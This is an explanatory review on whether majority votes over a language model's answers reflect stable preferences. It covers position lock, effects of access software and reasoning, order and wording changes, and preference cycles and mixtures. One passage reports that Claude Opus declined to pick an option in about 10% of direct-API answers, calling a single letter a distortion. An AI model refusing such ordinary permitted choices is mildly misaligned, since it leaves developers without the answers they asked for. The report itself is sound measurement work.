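### The same model through different software

Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek's model through a general program for running agents that allowed little reasoning. Such programs often add their own instructions to the user's question. The researchers then repeated the test through the companies' APIs, which let them send the question directly, and finally with reasoning allowed. The table gives the share of dilemmas that were locked.

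| Model | Original program | Direct API | API with reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

Opus's commitment score rose from 0.34 in the original test to 0.66 with the direct API, and was about the same, 0.64, with an allowance for reasoning. DeepSeek's model returns no answer without that allowance, so it has no score for the direct API alone, but with reasoning its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63. The low scores in the original test therefore came largely from how the researchers had accessed the models.

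The evidence for Opus doesn't establish that reasoning removed the position lock. The number of locked dilemmas first fell from 11 to seven with reasoning off in both conditions. It then fell to four when reasoning was allowed, but Opus reasoned in only 127 of those 720 answers, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. A completely indifferent model would be expected to show six locked dilemmas by chance, so the remaining four may not reflect position lock.

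Won and colleagues warn that the answers a model gives when allowed to reason aren't its "true" values either. They treat a locked answer as invalid because it reflects an option's position instead of its content. An answer that follows the content is valid, but only for the conditions under which the model gave it.

A change of access can reverse the winner of a vote. Moving from the command-line program to the direct API changed Opus's more common choice on four of the 18 dilemmas, Fable 5's on three and Claude Haiku 4.5's on two. GPT-5.5's more common choice stayed the same on every dilemma between the direct API and one other program, but changed on three when Won and colleagues used a third access route. A developer who tests a vote in one program may therefore get a different winner in the product that customers use.

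Hidden instructions are one likely cause of the difference between answers from the direct API and the command-line program. When Won and colleagues added typical agent instructions to the direct API, the probability of Opus's choices changed by an average of 17 percentage points, and Sonnet's by 13. Such instructions can therefore affect the choices, but adding them didn't bring Opus's answers closer to those from the command-line program, so the test doesn't identify which instructions caused the original difference.

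The instructions also affected whether the model chose an option. Through the direct API, Opus declined to choose in about 10% of its answers. One stated reason was that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. It never declined through the command-line program, and adding the agent instructions also stopped the refusals. A developer who counted votes only in the command-line program would therefore miss them.

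Refusals can create a false position lock. Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma. A program that searched for any A or B in the text counted letters from these refusals as votes, which made the dilemma appear locked. The lock disappeared when Won and colleagues counted only answers that began with A or B. Researchers can find such mistakes if they keep the full text of every sample.

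When Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English and retested eight of the models, the more common choice changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because when a model's answers split almost evenly, the more common choice can easily differ between two sets of 40 samples.

### Travel choices that held up better

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more stability in a different kind of choice. The researchers gave nine open-weight models a list of 300 US airports and asked where a traveller would fly. The models wrote out a probability for each likely destination rather than picking one airport. The researchers repeated each question up to 20 times and also tested choices of restaurants and household products.

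Huang and colleagues shuffled the airport list into 15 random orders for their main model, Llama 3.3 70B. Chicago O'Hare was among the five most probable destinations in all 15 orders, Dallas–Fort Worth in 14 and Denver in 10. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average overlap between the five most probable destinations in different responses from 0.93 to 0.81, where 1 means identical sets. Five rewordings of the prompt changed summary figures, such as the number of destinations and the highest probability, by about 10%.

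The study supports the claim that a model keeps choosing from a small group of favourites, but it doesn't show that the same favourite would win a vote under every order and wording. The top five can stay the same while the winner changes, and the highest probability can stay the same while the airport that has it changes.

A small pilot test came closer to an ordinary vote. Huang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B 300 times to name just one destination. It named O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2 and 97% of the time at 1.0. When the model wrote out probabilities instead, it gave its top destination only about 17%. The 97% vote share therefore measures how reliably the model names O'Hare when limited to one answer, not how strongly it favours O'Hare over other airports. The test with shuffled lists used the written probabilities, so it doesn't show whether O'Hare would still get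 97% of single answers in another order.

The favourites also differed between models. The 70B model chose the same top destination as the largest Llama, the 405B model, for 6 of 20 traveller profiles, and the same one as the 8B model for only one profile. A provider that replaces one model with another can therefore change a result that was stable in every test of the old model. Won and colleagues twice had to deal with an automatic software update during data collection, so developers should record the version of both the model and the program.

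### Money now or later

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). They also varied the order of the options, the labels, the description of the situation and the deadline for the money to arrive, which made 960 prompts per model.

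Without a deadline, the choice has no single right answer. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the models chose the later payment. The figures are averages over different versions of the prompt, with one response per version, so they are not vote shares for a single prompt.

| Model | Later payment listed second | Later payment listed first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 | 62 |
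| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92 | 100 | 96 |

Haiku mostly chose whichever option came second, so its average of 62% for waiting doesn't show a mild preference for the later payment. Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has only 4 billion parameters, preferred the later payment in both orders, so the newest or largest model isn't always the most stable.

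When Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a two-year deadline, the six-month payment became the right answer because only it could arrive in time. The same Qwen model instead chose whichever option came first, so its choice reversed in every pair of prompts that differed only in order. Without the deadline, its choice had stayed the same in 92% of such pairs. Stability on one question is therefore poor evidence of stability on another, even when the model, the format and most of the wording are the same.

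Changing the labels from a and b to x and y made almost no difference to the Qwen model. Its answers depended on an option's place in the list, not on a particular letter. Won and colleagues' test can't separate the effect of place from that of the letter, because it changes only which option is paired with each letter. A developer can separate them by varying the labels and the order independently.

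Some changes in the prompt ought to change the answer. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when that payment was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. A model that always waits for a large reward but only sometimes for a smaller one isn't inconsistent. Before testing, the developer therefore has to decide which features of the prompt are irrelevant. The order of the options clearly is, but the description of the situation may matter. In some models, the share choosing the later payment varied by more than 20 percentage points across eight descriptions, such as an individual's decision and a committee's. Some of that variation may be reasonable, because different people may reasonably weigh the future differently.

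### Choosing what to research next

Agents that do research also have to make choices without a known right answer. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. One option in each pair came from the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, read the project's goal and results, reasoned step by step and chose an option. Each model judged every pair once in each order, at temperature zero.

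Depending on the model, 12.5 to 28.7% of the choices changed when the order of the two options was reversed. A model that chose at random would change its choice on half of the pairs, and one that always chose the same position would change on all of them, so most choices depended on the content. In 15 to 36.2% of the pairs, the model chose the alternative over the authors' suggestion in both orders. Trehan and Chopra don't count these as mistakes, because the alternative might be the better project.

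With only one response per order, it isn't clear how many of the changes came from the order itself. Under random sampling, a model that picks the same option 90% of the time in either order would appear to reverse on 18% of pairs. Temperature zero reduces this noise, but the choice between nearly tied options can still vary from run to run, as the Thinking Machines test described earlier suggests. Taking several samples in each order would distinguish a real reversal from a close decision.

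Trehan and Chopra also tried four changes to the prompt on the 169 cases in which a model had chosen the alternative in both orders. On average, the models kept that choice in 67 to 80.5% of cases, depending on the change. When they didn't, their choice usually came to depend on the order instead of moving to the authors' suggestion. Two of the changes, dropping the model's role as a research assistant and rewording the question, shouldn't affect the choice. The other two removed the project's goal or asked what the authors would choose, which could reasonably lead to another answer. None of the four versions was a rerun of the original prompt, so some of the changed choices may again be noise.

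### The same trade-off in another situation

A model that makes the same choice under every order and wording may still choose differently in another situation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave Qwen models 27 questions that psychologists use to measure patience, each offering a small sum today or a larger one later. They raised the later sum until the model chose to wait. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in seven days. Yet in the investment questions without a deadline, all three tested versions of Qwen3-4B had chosen to wait ten years at least 96% of the time.

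Both tasks ask a model to choose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, but someone who saw only one result would predict the other wrongly. The most common answer on one task is therefore not enough to call the model patient in general. The tasks differ in the amounts, the delays, the setting and the instructions about reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the answer.

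Surveys of values have similar problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), as described by Won and colleagues, found that models' answers to survey questions moved toward an even split when the options appeared in random order. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys used to judge which culture's values a model shares. They found that the results changed considerably with how the questions were presented, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others. Repeating such a survey many times and keeping the majority answer to each question would make the results more repeatable but wouldn't solve either problem.

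### Why some choices are more stable than others

The stable and unstable results come from different tasks, answer formats and amounts of reasoning. No study here varies all three on the same questions, so only partial explanations of the difference are possible.

Whether the most common choice survives a change of order depends partly on how close the options are. How often a model picks each letter depends on the difference between its scores for the tokens A and B. Suppose that an option leads by 1 point because of its content, and that whichever option comes first gets 2 extra points. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the leading option 95% of the time when it is listed first and 27% of the time when it is listed second, so changing the order changes the winner of a large vote. If the option leads by 3 points instead, the figures are 99% and 73%, and it wins in both orders. This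 would help explain why large airports such as O'Hare keep their place while the winner of a close dilemma changes.

Lowering the temperature makes the problem harder to see. At a temperature of 0.5, the 95% and 27% in this example become 99.8% and 12%. Each vote is closer to unanimous, but the two orders still have opposite winners.

Voting also makes small order effects larger. Suppose a model picks an option 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. One sample from each order gives different choices 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Votes over 41 samples from each order give different winners about 83% of the time. Voting averages out random variation but leaves the effect of order, just as it leaves a systematic error on a question with a right answer.

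The answer format probably matters too. A model that must reply with one letter can keep repeating that letter, while a model that writes out airport names and probabilities has to refer to the options. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answered in the same format with and without a deadline and was stable only without one.

The evidence is mixed on whether letting models reason makes their choices more stable. DeepSeek's model went from complete position lock to choices that mostly followed the content, but Won and colleagues changed the program and allowed reasoning at the same time, so reasoning may not explain the change. In a separate test with the newer Claude Opus 5 and English prompts, they raised the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. The share of answers with reasoning rose from zero to 22%, but at most one of the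 18 dilemmas was locked at any setting, and the model followed the content even when it didn't reason at all. In Trehan and Chopra's study, the models reasoned every time and still changed up to 28.7% of their choices.

Reasoning can also make a choice less sensible. In the patience test without reasoning, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a later payment large enough for Qwen3-4B to choose to wait on 26 of 27 questions. With reasoning, they found one on only ten, even though they offered up to 20 times the immediate payment. For the larger Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number from eight to 12. A developer therefore has to test whether asking for reasoning makes a vote more stable.

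### Voting across different versions of a prompt

A developer can include these checks in the vote by spreading the samples over several versions of the prompt.

1. Decide which features shouldn't affect the answer. Write every combination of, for example, two orders and three wordings, which makes six prompts.
2. Draw the same number of samples from each prompt, using the model version, program, instructions and reasoning setting that the final product will use.
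3. Translate each letter back into the option behind it before counting. Count refusals and unclear answers separately.
4. Report the winner and vote share for each prompt before pooling anything.
5. If the winner changes, draw more samples from the prompts that disagree, to check whether the difference is chance.
6. If the reversal remains, report it as a result. The choice then depends on a feature that shouldn't matter.

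With more than two options, the developer can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. If the model compares the options in pairs, it needs to see each pair in both orders. Even then, its choices may form a cycle, which the next section covers.

The table shows two possible results with ten samples from each of the six prompts. It gives the number of votes for option X.

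| Result | X listed first | X listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild but steady preference | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 36 of 60 |
| Choice that depends on the order | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 36 of 60 |

Option X wins both pooled votes with 60%, but only the result that holds in both orders supports saying that the model prefers X. When the choice depends on the order, a developer who uses only one order can get a repeatable decision, but the developer has in effect made that decision by choosing which option to list first. It would be better to state a rule in the prompt, supply missing facts, or leave the decision to a person.

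In small samples, chance can look like an order effect or a stable preference. If a model is indifferent between two options, the number of votes for X will differ by six or more between two sets of 30 samples about 16% of the time, so a change from 18 votes to 12 isn't strong evidence of an order effect. The same option will also win a majority in both orders about 37% of the time. The developer should therefore compare vote shares as well as winners.

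The pooled share has a precise meaning, but a limited one. With K versions of the prompt and equal numbers of samples, it estimates

(1/K) × Σₖ P(X | prompt k)

This is the average probability of X over the versions the developer happened to write. Adding three more wordings that favour X would raise the average without any change in the model. An average over a few versions also can't rule out that an untried wording would reverse the model's choice.

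Even if one option wins under every order and wording, the result only describes how the model answers that question. Won and colleagues note that they measured what models say they would choose, not how they behave, and cite 2026 research that found a gap between models' stated values and their actions. An agent that always chooses fairness in a dilemma about shifts may still keep giving the same people the worst shifts when it draws up a real schedule. To find out, a developer has to let the agent draw up schedules in a test environment and check who gets which shifts.

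## Whether the votes come from one preference ordering or several

A model that chooses option A over option B in 70% of its samples may have one stable ranking of the options, called a preference ordering, with some random variation in its answers. It may instead have several orderings and answer from different ones in different samples. Voting recovers the ordering in the first case by removing the variation, but in the second case it merges the orderings, and the result may match none of them.

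Votes on a single pair of options can't show whether the model has one preference ordering or several, because a 70% share for one option is consistent with both. The difference can only appear when the model compares three or more options.

### How consistent rankings can add up to a cycle

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. They form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Condorcet showed that majority votes can produce a cycle even when every voter has transitive preferences. The table shows how this could happen in a model that uses each of three orderings a third of the time.

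| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Suppose the model draws a new ordering for every sample. If a developer takes one sample for each pair, the answers form the majority's cycle with probability (2/3)³ and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³, for a total of one third. If the developer holds a vote on each pair, the chance of a cycle is P³ + (1 − P)³, where P is the chance that a vote returns the majority's choice.

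The next table compares this mixture with a model that has only the ordering A, B, C and follows it in two thirds of its samples on every pair. For that model, the chance of a cycle is P(1 − P). The figures are percentages.

| Votes per pair | Three equally likely orderings | One ordering with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 42 | 19 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 11 | 68 | 11 |
| 41 | 96 | 1 |

With one sample per pair, the model with one preference ordering and the mixture of several both often produce cycles. With 41 votes per pair, the model with one ordering almost never does, while the mixture does 96% of the time. Voting removes the variation between samples, which makes the mixture's incoherence repeatable.

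If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the developer has no best option, and the final choice depends on which pair is compared first. Comparing A with B first makes C the final choice, for example, while comparing B with C first makes it A. An agent with such preferences might also pay a small fee to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where it started with less money.

These figures assume that the model draws an ordering independently for each sample. If the model kept one ordering for a whole conversation and used it to compare all three pairs, no conversation would contain a cycle. But if the developer ran 41 such conversations and counted the votes for each pair separately, the result would still be a cycle about 96% of the time.

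The developer could avoid cycles by having each sample rank all three options and voting once on the complete rankings. The winner is then always a consistent ranking, but in this example chance decides which of the three orderings wins, so two separate votes agree only a third of the time. If the model ranked the options A, B, C in 40% of samples and used each of the other two orderings in 30%, a large vote would reliably return A, B, C, although 60% of the samples put C above A. Exact matches between samples also become rarer as the list grows, since seven options have 5,040 possible orderings.

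Many mixtures of orderings don't produce cycles. Suppose a model ranks the options A, B, C in 60% of samples and C, B, A in the other 40%. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, and majority votes over many samples produce the ordering A, B, C. A model with one ordering and a 40% error rate on each pair would give the same vote shares. A consistent set of winners is therefore weak evidence that the model has only one ordering.

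### The case for one ordering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models develop more coherent preferences as they become larger. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones. For each selected pair, the model had to say which outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they drew ten samples in each order of the options at temperature 1 and pooled the 20 answers.

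They then fitted a random utility model, in which each option has one fixed score plus random noise and the option with the higher total wins. In their version, the noise follows a normal distribution, and its variance σ² can differ between options. If μ is an option's fixed score and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

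If x's fixed score is one point higher and both variances are 1, for example, x gets an expected 76% of the samples. The option with the higher fixed score gets more than half of the samples on average, so votes with many samples on every pair would not form a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes at random and calculated the probability of a cycle. It fell as models became larger, to below 1% for the largest, while random answers would give 25%. Larger models also had clearer preferences, and the fitted scores better predicted their choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The scores also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time.

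In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models chose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

These results don't rule out a mixture of orderings. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy only by whether the scores predict the more common answer to each pair. The mixture of A, B, C and C, B, A described above would therefore get perfect accuracy, even though 40% of its samples come from the opposite ordering. The low rate of cycles may also depend on which outcomes were compared. Cycles are most likely when options are close in value, and triples drawn at random from a list that includes both kayaks and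 asteroid impacts will often contain easy comparisons.

Pooling the two orders of the options also matters. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car, and a car over $1,000, in both orders, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models repeat a letter to express indifference, and they found that pooling the orders made the scores fit better. Their example supports the indifference interpretation for close choices, but position lock would give the same pooled share, as the previous section showed.

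#### Larger models

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it, so its choice had a consequence. More capable models tended to produce fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle probability.

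The trend is less certain without the six models that most strongly favoured one position. The correlation was then −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43, which was not statistically significant. In a separate test, where models chose between work tasks from different industries, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, also not significant. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because a preference that forms cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but it doesn't show whether the remaining choices come from one ordering.

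An ordering may also hold only in one setting. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, several wordings, and prompts filled with software code. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked countries in a different order when the deployment context changed.

### The case for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model's answers come from a "parliament of thoughts". They reason that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the ratings of many people who may also disagree. They use "preference" only to describe patterns in the answers and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

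They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair several times under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

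#### Testing for a single score

Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half of the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would violate the condition by 20 percentage points, even though there is no cycle.

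Small violations can arise by chance, so Chawla and colleagues compared the answers with what a single set of scores would produce.

1. They calculated how often each item won on average against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' averages into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell.
3. They used it to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers with the same number of comparisons as the real one.
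4. They compared the average violation in the real answers with the average violations in the artificial ones.

The real violations were significantly larger for nearly every model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of the model in the web-agent study, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

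The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. Its size varied greatly, with a median of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas.

#### Fitting a mixture

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings. The model first draws ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it compares the scores θ that the two items have in that ordering, again with some noise. The probability of choosing i over j is

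Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

They summarized the result with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ). This is 1 if one ordering has all the weight, 2 if two orderings share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90% to 10%. The table gives the results, with an asterisk where the fit converged poorly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
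|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The number of orderings depends on both the task and the model. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for the Moral Machine dilemmas but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B has nearly five for the dilemmas, and the analysis allowed at most five.

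Human answers to the same dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.57 preference orderings. The one with the most weight, 59%, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signals. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first of these, while Gemma 3 12B's orderings match neither.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether extra orderings only fit noise by predicting answers to pairs they had left out of the fitting. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on city populations and jokes, although some of those fits had produced three or more orderings.

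### How far the mixture results go

The better predictions suggest that one score per item misses a real pattern in some models' answers, but they don't show that a model contains several value systems. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations also took several orderings, even though populations have a known correct order. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in orderings that together had 41% of the weight and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular cities, and similar confusion could affect answers to a moral dilemma. They acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture from noise that affects several items together.

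The test for violations also rules out less than it seems to, because it assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise vary by item. Suppose A, B and C have fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0. A's noise has a standard deviation of 4, perhaps because its value depends on details that the prompt leaves out, and the others' noise has a standard deviation of ½. A language model with these scores would choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the choices come from a single ordering, which large votes would recover. Cycles among the winners of large votes would be stronger evidence against a single ordering.

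The labels are another possible cause of the violations. Chawla and colleagues' published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every sample of that pair. If a model prefers one of those letters, the item it labels gains an advantage under every wording and in both orders of presentation. Because other pairs have other letters, this bias could create violations even in a model with only one preference ordering. But it is unlikely to explain the better predictions for held-out pairs, which have their own random letters.

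In some cases, switching between orderings can't explain all of the violations. The mixture model found a single ordering for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas, yet they had a median excess of 3.3 percentage points. It also found a single ordering for OLMo 3 7B's answers on half-lives, which had a median excess of 7.7 points.

The exact counts are even less reliable, because four of the 28 fits converged poorly and the method became less accurate in tests on artificial data with five true orderings. None of the models was a frontier model, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

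### Testing both explanations on the same choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested both explanations on five larger or more widely used models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. The models chose the worse of two short descriptions of moral violations, such as harming someone physically or betraying a group. Seven kinds of violation form 21 pairs, and each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

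The vote shares come from the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "1" and "2", not from drawn samples. An unlimited number of samples would approach these shares. In 36 of the 60 sets, the winners of all 21 pairs fit one ranking. Random winners would do so in only 0.24% of sets, so the models' choices are far from random. But in the other 24 sets, even an unlimited vote on each pair would leave at least one cycle. Only eight sets fit one ranking with the winner taking at least 90% of the vote on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

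A mixture also has to satisfy a simple limit. No consistent ordering can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ordering agrees with at most two of these three statements. If the model uses each ordering with the same probability on every pair, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Condorcet's example is at this limit, since its three shares of two thirds add up to 2. A cycle with shares of 80% adds up to 2.4, so no such mixture can produce it. Choices without a cycle can also exceed the limit. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half of the time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

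Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with a mixture. At least 11 sets therefore fitted neither a mixture nor a single ranking. One possible reason is that the model's choices depend on different considerations for different pairs of options. For example, comparing physical harm with betrayal may bring up suffering, while comparing betrayal with disrespect may bring up duty.

Wasson and colleagues also found that pooling can create an ordering. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the winners formed a consistent ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. A developer who pools votes over several versions of a prompt should therefore check each version for cycles before pooling.

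All five models answered without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons, so position probably accounts for some of the inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues also didn't check whether the models classified the violations as people do. The results show how the models ranked these particular descriptions, but not necessarily the moral principles behind them.

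### Whether the winner is the model's preference

If one ordering explains a model's choices, it is reasonable to call the winner the model's preference under the tested conditions. More samples then give a better estimate of that ordering, and the same scores help predict the model's choices between other options. Even so, such a preference may not affect how the model behaves. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to motivate better work with models' preferences and found no reliable effect.

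If the choices come from a mixture of preference orderings, the winner is closer to an election result than to a single preference. In the example with opposite orderings, A beats C by 60 to 40, but 40% of users who ask once get an answer from an ordering that puts C first. Calling A "the model's preference" without giving the vote share hides this disagreement. If the pairwise winners form a cycle, the developer can say which option won each pair, but not which of the three the model prefers overall.

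A developer whose model has to choose between "approve", "refuse" and "ask the customer" can test whether the votes come from one preference ordering by holding a large vote on each of the three pairs, with the options presented in both orders. If the winners form a cycle, a single ordering is unlikely to explain the choices. If the winners' three vote shares, written as fractions, add up to clearly more than 2, a fixed mixture of orderings can't explain them either.

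If there is no cycle, the developer can draw new samples that rank all three options. Most of the rankings that differ from the usual one should swap two neighbouring options if the votes come from one noisy ordering, whereas many would be complete reversals if they come from two opposite orderings. This test isn't conclusive, because writing out a full ranking may make the model more consistent than comparing two options at a time does.
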